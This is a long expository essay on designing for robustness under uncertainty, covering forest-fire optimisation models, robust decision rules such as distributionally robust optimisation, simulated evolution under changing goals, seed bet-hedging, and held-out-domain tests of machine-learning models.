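The extra factor is close to 1 for small patches, so it mainly shrinks the largest ones. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells with a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, the mean yield was 0.904 for the plain optimum, 0.900 with α = −3 and 0.888 with α = −5, but very large fires became far rarer. With α = −5, fire sizes followed the old power law over only about the lowest fifth of their range.

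That looks like a very small sacrifice for the protection, although Newman and colleagues warn that it could be larger in other models. The protection is against bad luck under the expected spark pattern, which is different from a change in the pattern. They conjecture that the risk-averse forest would also be more robust to changes in the spark pattern and to gaps in the firebreaks, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this.

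The two-region forest gives the conjecture some support. Suppose each northern patch in the plain optimum covers 5% of the forest, which makes each southern patch 21.6% (ignoring that a region must hold a whole number of patches). With α = −3 and the same amount of firebreak, the sizes become about 5.6% and 17.2%. The expected loss rises from 6.7% of the forest to 6.8%, and the loss after a swap falls from 20% to 16%. But risk aversion helps here only if sparks shift towards the south, where they used to be rare. If they all moved to the north, the risk-averse forest would lose 5.6% instead of 5%, because its northern patches are larger.

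No published study seems to test the conjecture itself. The closest is an experiment in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues, 2011), which divided a simulated forest among separate owners who each cared only about the trees on their own plot. Lightning struck most often near one corner. Once the owners had settled on their planting, the experimenters moved the centre of the lightning to random places and measured the average result. Forests with 16 to 1,024 owners suffered much less from the move than a forest with a single planner.

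Owners far from the dangerous corner had built firebreaks to protect themselves from their neighbours' fires. With 16 owners, the firebreaks were already spread almost evenly, although nobody had planned for a change in the lightning. Under the original lightning, forests with fewer than 256 owners stayed fairly close to the single planner's result. But with thousands of owners, plots were too small for firebreaks to be worth the land, and when planting was free, the forest's total yield fell almost to nothing.

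The experiment also complicates the conjecture. The 90th percentile of fire size rose steadily with the number of owners. These forests coped better with changed lightning even though large fires had become more common, so thinning out the tail is evidently not the only way to get this kind of robustness. It remains unclear whether it works reliably.

### Do real fires fit the model?

HOT attracted interest partly because it predicts a power law, and records of real wildfires look roughly like one. But the forest model predicts the wrong slope. Newman and colleagues point out that the probability of a real fire of at least size s is roughly proportional to s^(−1/2), so about half the fires that reach a given size also reach four times that size, while the model predicts one eighth.

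*Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) gets a much better match from a simpler HOT model that has no map. The model sorts fires into categories with different probabilities and divides a fixed amount of resources among them to minimise the expected area burnt. It does predict s^(−1/2), with cut-offs for the smallest and largest fires. It fits four fire catalogues from the United States and Australia, and also about 800 fires in Los Padres National Forest in California. The 15 largest of those fires accounted for half the area burnt there in 85 years.

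Moritz and colleagues then simulated fires in the nearby Santa Monica Mountains in detail, using real terrain, vegetation and weather. The simulation produced almost the same distribution, although the program didn't optimize anything. They suggest that evolution had already organized the vegetation, but acknowledge that the match doesn't prove this. It could also mean that fires produce such a distribution without any optimization.

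It isn't clear that fire sizes follow a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) reports that a stretched exponential, whose tail eventually falls faster, fits forest fire sizes much better than a power law. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), fire sizes in Angola fit either a power law or a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve), while those in Canada fit a log-normal. *Wildfire Prediction to Inform Fire Management* (2013) describes earlier work that found power laws only over limited ranges of sizes.

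The largest of these comparisons, *Accounting for Extremes in Modeling the Size and Likelihood of Large Fires* (Asadian, Zaerpour and colleagues, 2026), fitted three distributions to 30,331 large American fires and found that none was best in every region or at every scale. A distribution fitted to the whole record could misjudge the probability of an extremely large fire by a factor of up to a thousand.

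Carlson and Doyle describe their model as at best remotely connected with forest management. Its arithmetic holds for any system that has to divide limited protection among hazards, but the fit to wildfire records is weak evidence that real systems work this way. The thousandfold errors are a more practical concern, because many design methods start from an estimate of how often events occur.

### Five rules for choosing a design

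Under the **expected-value rule**, a designer picks the option with the best average result. *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention* (2024) uses it to place firebreaks on at most 5% of the landscape's cells so as to minimise the expected number of burnt cells. A forester who is unsure of the spark pattern can still use the rule if they can put a probability on that doubt. If there is a 10% chance that north and south have swapped, the overall chances are 0.82 and 0.18. Designing for those chances makes the patches more equal and cuts the loss after a swap from 3.99k to 3.02k, while raising the loss under the usual spark pattern only from 1.33k to 1.38k.

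**Worst-case design**, or minimax, needs no such probability. The forester lists the possible patterns, finds the worst result of each design and chooses the design whose worst result is least bad. For the swap, that design is the even forest.

Under **minimax regret**, the forester chooses the design with the smallest maximum regret. A design's regret under a given pattern is its loss minus the smallest loss any design could have achieved under that pattern. In the swap example this again gives the even forest, but the two rules often disagree. Suppose instead that the forester doesn't know whether the chances are still 0.9 and 0.1 or have become 0.5 and 0.5. Worst-case design still gives the even forest, which loses 1.82k under both patterns. Its regret is zero if the chances have become equal, but 0.49k if they haven't. Patches of about 1.36k and 2.58k lose 1.48k under the usual pattern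 and 1.97k under the equal one, so their regret is about 0.15k in either case.

**Distributionally robust optimisation**, or DRO, is worst-case design for a set of probability distributions near a reference distribution, which usually comes from past data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give the standard form:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{P:\;d_W(P,\hat P)\,\le\, r}\;\mathbb{E}_P\,[f(x,z)]$$

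Here x is the design, z is what happens (in this case, where the spark lands), f(x,z) is the resulting loss, and P̂ is the distribution of the past data. The Wasserstein distance d_W measures how much probability you have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The radius r is the largest distance from P̂ that the designer prepares for. When r is zero, DRO is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on past data.

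If north and south are one unit apart, shifting 10 percentage points of spark probability from one to the other is a distance of 0.1. With that radius, the worst case is a spark probability of 0.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south, because the southern patches are larger. The best patch sizes for that case are 1.21k in the north and 3.05k in the south. At a radius of 0.4, the best design is the even forest. Increasing the radius further doesn't change the design, because the even forest loses the same amount wherever the spark lands.

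**Robust satisficing** replaces the radius with a target. The designer names an acceptable loss τ under the reference distribution, and then looks for the design whose loss rises most slowly above τ as conditions move away from that reference:

$$\min_{x,\;\kappa \ge 0}\;\kappa \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_P\,[f(x,z)] \le \tau + \kappa\, d_W(P,\hat P) \;\text{ for every } P$$

The number κ is the design's fragility. A forester who accepts a loss of 1.40k with the usual sparks gets patches of 1.21k and 3.05k, the same as under DRO with a radius of 0.1. The fragility is 1.84k. A complete swap is a distance of 0.8, so the loss can reach 1.40k + 0.8 × 1.84k, or 2.87k. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for convex problems, a suitable radius and a suitable target always lead to the same design. To set the radius, the designer has to judge how far conditions might shift,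 whereas setting the target means deciding how much loss is acceptable while they don't.

These are the results for the two-region forest, all with the same amount of firebreak:

| Rule | Patches, north and south | Loss with usual sparks | Loss after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | k and 4.33k | 1.33k | 3.99k |
| Expected value with a 10% chance of a swap | 1.17k and 3.22k | 1.38k | 3.02k |
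| DRO with radius 0.1, or satisficing with target 1.40k | 1.21k and 3.05k | 1.40k | 2.87k |
| Worst case or minimax regret over both patterns | 1.82k and 1.82k | 1.82k | 1.82k |

### What the designer must specify first

Each of these rules requires the designer to specify something in advance. The expected-value rule needs a probability for every outcome. Worst-case design needs a set of conditions to search, and minimax regret also needs a list of designs to compare. DRO needs a reference distribution, a way to measure distance from it and a radius. Robust satisficing covers every distribution, but only over outcomes z for which the designer has already defined a loss, and its guarantee weakens as the distance from the reference distribution grows.

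In practice, people build these sets from the past. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) gives each way of managing a forest two levels of fire damage, the expected level and a worse one equal to the expected level plus a measure of spread, whose multiplier is fixed at 1. The scenarios are combinations of these levels. *Robust Capacity Expansion under Wildfire Ignition Risk and High Renewable Penetration* (2026), which concerns power lines that can start fires, uses each line's historical average risk, its historical deviation and a cap on the total deviation. Both methods prepare for worse than the average year, but someone has to decide how much worse, and they can't determine that from past records if the future is unlike the past.

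*Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025) shows what DRO can do within such limits, using an electric mast among other structures. The mast design with the best average performance did best under the three loads that the engineers expected, but poorly under the others. The DRO designs did somewhat worse under the three expected loads, but their performance remained steady under the others. According to the paper, DRO can account for loads missing from the reference distribution, provided they are "close" to some that are in it.

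A larger radius alone can't account for embers that cross the firebreaks, because the adversary in the DRO formula can change P, the probability of each spark location, but not f, the damage a spark does. The forester could include wind in z and define the loss for each combination of wind and spark. Ember storms would then belong to a known family of events, but only if the forester had thought of them. Bark beetles, which fly from patch to patch and kill trees without any spark, would require another addition to the model.

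Combinations of changes cause a similar difficulty. A forester may have planned separately for a swap and for wind that carries embers across narrow breaks. If a drought brings both, the loss depends on how many southern patches burn together, and neither plan includes that number.

Moritz and colleagues added a flammable foreign grass to their fire simulations. The grass grew in the first years after each fire, and most sparks then started fires that spread easily through it. These fires left more burnt ground for the grass to take over, until most fires covered essentially the whole landscape. The spark pattern had stayed the same, so a larger set of spark patterns would not have covered this change.

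### Is worst-case design too cautious?

The usual complaint about worst-case design is that it worsens everyday performance and may never be needed. The size of that loss varies a great deal. Newman and colleagues' risk-averse forester gave up less than two percentage points of yield. In an example from *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025), cutting the probability of failure to about a tenth roughly quadrupled the quantity the designers wanted to minimise. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on sending relief convoys through dangerous areas, expresses the trade-off as a single weight on risk. If the weight is too small, the convoys hardly diversify their routes, and if it is too large, the plan wastes vehicles or leaves people without supplies.

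A list can also be so pessimistic that it makes a designer reckless. If a forester deciding how much firebreak to build adds the unstoppable ember storm to the list of possible fires, every design has the same worst case, a total loss, and the designs differ only in how much land the firebreaks take up. A forester who follows the worst-case rule will therefore build none. Under minimax regret, the forester still builds some, because firebreaks cause regret in an ember storm only over the land they take up, while having none causes enormous regret in an ordinary fire, which would then burn the whole forest. The plain worst-case rule is flawed here because adding a disaster that no design can influence should not change which design is chosen.

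One reply to the charge of over-caution is to make the set of scenarios more realistic. *Large-Scale Resilience Planning for Wildfire-Prone Electricity-System via Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) first estimates a range for the number of fires that each section of a power line might start. Planning for the top of every range would mean preparing for a season in which every section starts its maximum number of fires. The planners therefore assign sections to groups at random and cap the total deviation in each group. The cap keeps bad seasons in the set but removes some implausible ones. This method assumes that past data show how unlikely it is for all sections to reach their maximums together, and an unfamiliar shock could change that likelihood.

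A designer can also choose partial protection. In the two-region forest, DRO with a radius of 0.1 adds 0.06k to the usual loss and saves 1.12k after a swap. Going all the way to the even forest adds another 0.43k and saves another 1.05k. The first steps away from the optimum add little loss because yield changes little near its peak. Carlson and Doyle similarly note that engineers often accept less than the highest yield to gain some tolerance for flaws.

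The bounds that Li and colleagues proved in 2026 say more precisely when caution pays. Earlier guarantees for DRO mostly covered either new data from unchanged conditions or the worst distribution in the set. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss under the conditions that actually arrive, compared with the best decision for those conditions. Let d be the distance between the old and new distributions, and L the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Their bounds then contain the following terms:

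$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary training:} &\quad L\,d\\
\text{DRO:} &\quad L\,\max(d-r,\,0) + \Lambda_r\\
\text{robust satisficing:} &\quad \kappa\,d + \varepsilon
\end{aligned}$$

All three bounds also include the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the old and new conditions, and a statistical error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of past observations. Because they account for this error, the bounds hold for a limited amount of data and are called finite-sample bounds.

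In DRO, caution adds the term Λ_r to the bound. This term measures how much the loss of the best decision for the old conditions could rise within the radius. Since the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, Λ_r is never more than L × r. If the radius is no larger than the real shift, Λ_r therefore can't exceed the reduction in the other term, and DRO's bound is no worse than that of ordinary training, apart from statistical error. If the radius is larger than the real shift, DRO's bound can be worse. In robust satisficing, the designer accepts an extra loss of ε on the past data, and in return κ, which is never larger than L, replaces L.

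These are upper limits on losses, not forecasts. Li and colleagues give an example in which someone chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between x × z and 1. In the past z has always been 1, so ordinary training gives x = 1 and a loss of zero. DRO with any radius below 1 also gives x = 1, so it adds no protection. With a radius above 1, DRO gives x = 0, which loses 1 whatever z is. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4, which loses 0.6 if z stays at 1. If z rises to 3, it loses 0.2, while ordinary training loses 2.

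The example supports the complaint about over-caution for small shifts but contradicts it for large ones. The better method depends on what the designer knows about the shift. The bounds favour DRO when the designer knows the shift's size but not its direction, because the radius can be set to that size. They can favour robust satisficing when the designer knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size. For example, when κ is 60% of L, satisficing has the smaller shift term if the estimated distance is at most 40% of the true distance.

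Li and colleagues also applied both methods to stock planning for a network where demand rises by an uncertain amount. Planners can order stock in advance or pay for transfers and emergency orders later. When early orders were cheap and planners had greatly underestimated the rise, satisficing cost less in total than DRO. Its advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and disappeared when planners had overestimated the rise. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible with no information about the shift beyond past data, which fits older impossibility theorems by Ben-David and colleagues.

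When systems compete, a cautious one may disappear before the shock it was prepared for arrives, a danger that no bound on losses captures. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, let 1,000 small model forests mutate and compete for space. They judged half of the forests, the "tortoises", by their average yield over all possible sparks, and the rest, the "hares", by the result of a single spark in each generation. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died.

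The hares replaced firebreaks with trees where sparks were rare and crowded out the tortoises for long periods. Then a spark landed there and killed nearly all the hares. The tortoises survived and spread, but the hares soon outcompeted them again. Both types lasted only because the experimenters had reserved 50 places for each. Without those places, one type took over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. Tortoises then lasted indefinitely, but if the hares had taken over, a rare spark eventually killed every forest.

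## Simulated evolution under changing goals

The model forests of Zhou and colleagues tended to lose their firebreaks between disasters, because selection favours whatever works in current conditions. Yet many living things adapt readily to environments their ancestors never met. Biologists can use simulations to study how this is possible, changing the environment on a schedule and repeating the experiment many times.

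### Circuits with a changing task

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules. Each circuit had up to twelve NAND gates, simple components from which engineers can build any logical operation. It received four inputs, each 0 or 1, and produced one output. One goal was

$$(x \;\text{XOR}\; y)\;\;\text{OR}\;\;(w \;\text{XOR}\; z)$$

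XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ, so a perfect circuit outputs 1 if x differs from y, if w differs from z, or both. A variant of the goal replaces one XOR with EQ, which gives 1 when its inputs are the same:

$$(x \;\text{EQ}\; y)\;\;\text{OR}\;\;(w \;\text{XOR}\; z)$$

A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. The two goals require different outputs in the eight cases where w equals z, so a circuit that is perfect for one goal scores 50% on the other.

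The program began with 5,000 random circuits, each with a 104-bit genome that specified its wiring. In every generation, it copied the fitter circuits more often, mixed pairs of genomes and added random mutations. Some populations had the same goal for 100,000 generations, while for others the goal switched every 20 generations between variants with the same subgoals. The RNA experiment used 500 molecules, and the goal was to fold into a particular shape, such as a clover leaf with three hairpins. At each switch, one hairpin in the goal shape became an open loop, or an open loop became a hairpin.

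After a few thousand generations of switching between goals, populations often adapted to the return of an earlier goal within a single generation, through one or two mutations. Fixed-goal populations needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to reach the same goals. But the changing-goal populations had met these goals before, so this result shows only that they retained something from their past.

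### Goals that neither population had met

Parter and colleagues then tested both kinds of population on goals that were new to both. Some of these goals combined familiar subgoals in a new way. For instance, circuits might have evolved under goals with EQ on the left and goals with EQ on the right, but never under a goal with EQ on both sides. The researchers put equal numbers from each kind of population into one population and let them compete. Descendants of the changing-goal circuits took over in about 75% of runs, and descendants of the changing-goal RNA molecules in about 68%.

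Other goals contained an unfamiliar subgoal, such as AND in place of XOR. Across 20 such goals, the changing-goal circuits won about 70% of the competitions, and their advantage was larger for harder goals. The RNA molecules had no significant advantage.

The advantage disappeared for randomly chosen goals. Circuits from each background won about half of the competitions, and changing-goal populations adapted as slowly as fixed-goal ones or more slowly.

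The reason is that all the earlier goals had the same form. A circuit could compare x with y, compare w with z, and then combine the two answers:

$$u(x,y,w,z) = f\big(g(x,y),\,h(w,z)\big)$$

Only 520 of the 65,536 possible goals with four inputs and one output have this form, so the changing-goal circuits were better prepared for less than 1% of all possible goals. This helps greatly if future goals also have this form, but not otherwise, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

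Experience with varied goals did not by itself prepare populations for new ones. When the goal switched between two randomly chosen functions, populations typically found no solution that could adapt quickly to both, and they did very poorly on new goals.

Faster mutation may help more with changes unrelated to earlier ones. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2025) reports that simulated populations in changing environments evolved both higher mutation rates and a bias towards beneficial mutations. The bias sped up adaptation to environments the populations had already met, while the higher mutation rates helped in completely new ones. But faster mutation also produces more harmful mutations, so it harms many individuals and helps only a few.

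### Modules and switches

Circuits that evolved towards a fixed goal had no clear internal parts, even though the goal was easy to divide. Under changing goals, circuits evolved separate modules: one for x and y, one for w and z, and one that combined their outputs. Although modularity was not directly rewarded, it evolved because the goal changed one part at a time, and a circuit with separate parts could follow those changes with little rewiring.

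Modules also limited the damage from mutations. In the changing-goal circuits, a typical mutation altered about 1% of the outputs of gates outside its own module, compared with 4% in the fixed-goal circuits. Within its own module it altered slightly more, 14% compared with 12%.

Certain single mutations could turn a module from XOR into EQ. To find them, Parter and colleagues measured how closely each position in the genome followed the current goal:

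$$I(X_i;T) = H(X_i) - H(X_i \mid T)$$

Here H(X_i) is the uncertainty about the digit at position i, and H(X_i|T) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the goal T. If a position always holds 0 under one goal and 1 under another, knowing the goal removes all the uncertainty. In one circuit, two of the 104 positions stood out, each for a different goal. Most of the wiring for a response was already in place, so a mutation at one of these positions only had to switch it on.

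The populations that evolved under changing goals were genetically less diverse than the fixed-goal populations, although one might expect them to be more diverse, with a few individuals that happen to suit each goal. Each individual carried the preparation in its own genome, which left fewer positions free to vary.

The drawback of this readiness was that the circuits usually had more gates than the current goal required. Once the goal stopped changing and extra gates reduced fitness, the readiness faded within a few tens of generations.

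Living bacteria can also lose protection while they adapt to steady conditions. In a long-running laboratory experiment, twelve populations of *E. coli* tended to become more susceptible to antibiotics. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* attributes this to side effects of beneficial mutations rather than to the decay of unused genes. Such decay should be fastest in populations with very high mutation rates, but those populations had not become significantly more susceptible than the others.

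It is less clear whether tolerance of mutations helps or hinders later adaptation. Parter and colleagues' fixed-goal populations tolerated mutations better but adapted more slowly. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment with the opposite result. Researchers first selected strongly for a yellow fluorescent protein, then for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins tolerated mutations better, which helped them evolve the new colour faster.

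### Learning too much from the past

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, compared a population's past environments to the examples used to train a machine-learning model. Such a model can over-fit, matching its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The researchers predicted that evolution would fail in the same way, and that the usual remedies for over-fitting would work for evolution too.

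Kouvaris and colleagues simulated a network of genes that influence one another and produce a body pattern, drawn as an insect with or without features such as wings and antennae. Eight target patterns combined the same four features in different ways. The network evolved towards only three of these, with the target switching among them. The researchers then started the evolved network from random states to see which patterns it tended to produce.

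The result depended on how fast the targets changed. With a new target every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When each target lasted four million generations, the network could produce only the first. At 40,000 generations per target, it produced all three and three of the five patterns that had never been targets, though it was still biased towards the past targets. The network did not produce the whole family at any speed. In a run at moderate speed, the match to the whole family improved at first and then worsened, while the match to past targets kept improving.

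Adding random noise to the targets delayed this over-fitting but did not prevent it. A charge for connections between genes worked better:

$$\text{fitness} = \text{match to the current target} - \lambda \times \text{cost of connections}$$

The form of the penalty on connections affects which ones remain. If the penalty depends on the square of each connection's strength, a connection of strength 0.1 adds only 0.01, so many weak connections remain. If it depends on the strength itself, the same connection adds 0.1, and connections that contribute little disappear. With this second kind of penalty, the network produced all eight patterns after exposure to only three of them. If λ was too large, however, the network learned nothing useful.

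The cost reduced fitness immediately, so selection could favour simpler networks without foresight. But simplicity suited this family because its four features varied independently, so any link between, say, wings and antennae could only reflect a coincidence in the three examples. If wings were useless without antennae, the same cost might remove a useful link.

Parter and colleagues' circuits lost their readiness under a similar penalty, but the circuits' goal had stopped changing by then. A plausible explanation is that a changing goal keeps useful modules in use, so a penalty removes mainly parts that no goal requires.

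### Variety instead of foresight

In these simulations, descendants adapt after the change. A population can also be prepared beforehand if its members behave differently from one another, so that some survive whatever happens. Biologists call this bet-hedging. The classic model, which the ecologist Dan Cohen published in 1966, is about desert plants that live for one year.

Each year a share g of the plant's seeds germinates, and the rest stay dormant in the soil. In a wet year every germinated seed produces Y new seeds, and in a dry year it produces none. A dormant seed survives the year with probability s. The number of seeds is therefore multiplied by

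$$gY + (1-g)s \;\text{ in a wet year,} \qquad (1-g)s \;\text{ in a dry year}$$

Suppose half the years are wet, Y is 5 and all dormant seeds survive:

| Share that germinates | Wet year | Dry year | One wet and one dry year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | × 5 | × 0 | × 0 |
| 3/8 | × 2.5 | × 0.625 | × 1.56 |
| 1/16 | × 1.25 | × 0.94 | × 1.17 |
| None | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

Plants whose seeds all germinate have the highest expected number of seeds next year, 2.5 times as many as this year, but they die out in the first dry year. Because growth multiplies from year to year, long-run growth depends on the product (1 + 4g)(1 − g), where g is the fraction of seeds that germinate. The product is largest when g is 3/8. At that fraction, the population grows by an average of 25% a year over the long run, even though the seeds have no information about the weather.

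The best share of seeds to germinate still depends on how often dry years occur. If three years in four are dry, a population in which 3/8 of the seeds germinate shrinks by 39% every four years, while one in which 1/16 germinate grows by 3%. A single fixed share can therefore hedge against what Knight called risk, where the probabilities are known, but not against uncertainty, where they are unknown.

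A mixture of hedges gives more protection than a single one. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of seeds of both types, and they don't compete for space. Whatever the weather, the total will always be at least half of what it would have been if every seed had been of the better type. With 100 types in equal numbers, it would be at least a hundredth. This loss can be small compared with decades of compound growth, and nobody has to estimate the probability of rain. However, the mixture must contain a type that can cope. If a new fungus kills every type of seed, the population still dies out.

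A mixture can also lose its protection during ordinary times. After 20 years, half of them wet and half dry, the more cautious type makes up only about 5% of the seeds. Where space is limited, that type could disappear before the long drought comes.

### The case for filtering designs

Lehman and colleagues argue more broadly for variety. They call evolution's long series of filters "diversify-and-filter", and they think science and market competition largely work the same way. They call the usual practice in machine learning "anticipate-and-train".

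According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution has two advantages besides variation and filtering. Each species' adaptations change the surroundings of other species, which creates problems they have not met before. Mutations can also change anything about an organism, including how it learns, whereas engineers usually choose the learning method in advance.

Their main target is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The standard measure of success is a sum in which later rewards R count for less:

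$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. Selection on lineages has no such cut-off. Trilobites, for example, flourished for over 200 million years before better-adapted predators, such as early jawed fish, drove them into decline.

Lehman and colleagues also point out that companies often deploy many copies of the same trained agent. A situation that makes one copy fail can make them all fail at once, much as a dry year kills all of a plant's offspring if every seed sprouts that year.

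Their leading example of success is the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. It outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes, although its ancestors had never lived in those lakes. They contrast it with a driving system trained only in the United States, which they doubt could cope on British roads. But the lakes had fresh water, food and hard surfaces to cling to, as the mussel's earlier habitat did, so they may have been a new combination of familiar conditions.

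### Skill or luck?

Citing the mussels as evidence of robustness is also survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by its successes. Other organisms may have crossed the Atlantic in the same tanks and died on arrival.

Suppose 1,000 lineages each have a 10% chance of dying out in every crisis, purely by luck. About 120 of them will survive 20 crises, but each survivor will still have a 10% chance of dying out in the next one. Lehman and colleagues rely on the "Lindy effect", the idea that a solution with a long record is more likely to last than an untested one, but there is no such effect when survival is pure luck.

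Filtering works if lineages differ in a lasting way. If half have a 10% risk of extinction in each crisis and the other half a 30% risk, about 60 of the first kind will survive 20 crises and probably none of the second. Checking whether the extinction rate falls is therefore one way to tell skill from luck. Here it would fall from 20% to 10%, whereas with pure luck it would stay the same.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports such a test on living bacteria. One form of the bacterium makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its liquid, and the other does not make cellulose. Every few days, each lineage had to produce the other form by mutation. The experimenters discarded lineages that failed and replaced them with copies of successful ones. The experiment used four groups of eight lineages and lasted three years.

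In one group, lineages evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA in a key gene. Repeats make copying errors more likely, and these raised the mutation rate at that spot about 10,000-fold. The errors turned the gene off and on, so the bacteria could move quickly between the two forms. Extinctions in this group fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Barnett and colleagues also identified the responsible DNA and measured its effect, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

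Two other groups evolved mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome. The fourth died out at the 48th switch, so an observer who saw only the final survivors would not know about it.

The experiment is good evidence that filtering can produce lineages that are better at adapting. But the bacteria always switched between the same two forms, so the experiment did not test whether they could cope with anything new.

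### Who pays for the failures?

All four groups of bacteria would have died out early if the experimenters had not replaced failed lineages with copies of successful ones. Filtering needs spare designs, a way to copy the good ones, and a great many trials. Parter and colleagues' program went through 500 million circuits in each run to get a circuit of at most twelve gates. Discarding failed circuits does almost no harm, but no health ministry would let a quarter of its hospitals collapse in every crisis to improve the rest.

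A lineage can also survive even when most of its members don't. In Cohen's model, every seed that germinates in a dry year dies. A circuit that was perfect for one goal is wrong half the time just after the goal changes, and only its descendants recover. Survival of the lineage is enough for a company that can replace a faulty program with a copy of a better one, but not for a patient in a hospital that has lost power.

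Lehman and colleagues can answer part of this objection, because selection on lineages can produce robust individuals. Mice fear open spaces, and toads avoid any large moving thing. Such rules can protect an animal from a predator its ancestors never met, because they do not depend on recognising it. Like spare fuel, they give all-purpose protection but have a drawback, since the animal loses some food and time with each false alarm.

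### Attempts to copy evolution

Lehman and colleagues do not recommend replacing machine learning with standard evolutionary algorithms, whose populations tend to converge quickly on one design. They propose, among other things, training a varied set of agents and eliminating those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. This would add variety, but a person or model would still have to think of each test. They also propose letting competing language models learn from text in the order people wrote it. Each new year of text would then contain surprises that nobody had arranged, although all of them would come from the past.

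*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the argument and suggests using ordinary optimisation for well-defined problems and an open-ended search for novelty to deal with unknown unknowns. The paper does not test this suggestion.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and mutate programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 opponents written by people. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one of the evolved programs could win or draw, but a single evolved program could do so against only 27.9% on average. The variety was useful only to someone who could see the opponent and then pick the right program.

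Kumar and colleagues then evolved programs in rounds, with each new program competing against the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, individual programs got better against human-written opponents they had never met, and one won or drew about 85% of its games. Programs from 96 separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code. This supports the idea that competitors can supply useful new tests. However, all the opponents played the same game by the same rules, so they were new only in how they played.

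A source of tests that never stops producing novelty is harder to build. In *Genesis* (2026), a simulation of evolution, activity continued in 7 of 12 runs after the experimenters removed the goal, but their measure of open-ended growth levelled off in all seven. They then let the organisms alter their surroundings, hoping this would keep producing new challenges, but that was not enough.

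## Experiments on trained models in unfamiliar domains

Researchers can test a model on an unfamiliar domain by holding out a domain of real data instead of simulating one. PACS, a popular image collection, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, including dogs, guitars and houses. A researcher might train a model on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on the sketches.

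### How to hold out a domain

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, describe the design in a general form and apply it to software that predicts where road users will go next. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and followed these steps:

1. **Choose what will differ.** In one version, they counted the road users in each scene who had no influence on what the car did.
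2. **Withhold one end of the range.** They set aside the 15% of scenes with the highest counts.
3. **Train and tune on the rest.** The models never met the withheld scenes during this step.
4. **Test on the withheld scenes.** They first deleted the irrelevant road users, which ideally would not change a model's predictions for the car.
5. **Repeat with a random split.** This shows how much the error rises when there is no deliberate shift.

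The Wayformer model predicts several places where a road user might end up. The best of six predictions was off by an average of 2.43 m on familiar scenes and 2.94 m on the withheld scenes, an increase of 21%. With a random split, the error rose by only about 1%.

A crude predictor that ignored the map and all other road users was inaccurate, with an error of 12.8 m after the shift, but it seemed more robust because that error had risen by only 12%. A weak model has little performance to lose, so Navarro and colleagues score both how good a model is and how much of its performance it keeps.

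Tuning can easily spoil such an experiment. If a researcher tries 20 settings and keeps the one that does best on sketches, the sketches have influenced the model, even though it never trained on them. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, sort methods by what they need from the new domain. Transfer learning needs labelled examples and domain adaptation needs unlabelled ones. Domain generalisation needs none, so it is the only one of the three that is possible before a shock nobody has foreseen.

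Researchers choose which domain to withhold, so even a carefully withheld domain is new only to the model. A model tested on sketches for the first time, for example, still has to recognize categories it learned in training, such as dogs, guitars and houses. These experiments therefore mostly test unfamiliar shifts of known types and new combinations of familiar parts.

### What each method assumes

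Ordinary training works if new data resemble the training data. Other methods replace that assumption with a different one.

**Learning stable features.** Suppose the X-ray machine at one hospital prints a small mark on every image, and that hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases. A model can score well by detecting the mark, but will fail elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features φ(X) whose relation to the label, P(Y|φ(X)), is the same in every training domain. Domain-adversarial training instead removes features that a second network could use to identify an image's domain. Both methods assume that what was stable across the training domains will stay stable in the new one. If every training hospital used the same mark in the same way, neither method could detect that the mark was unreliable.

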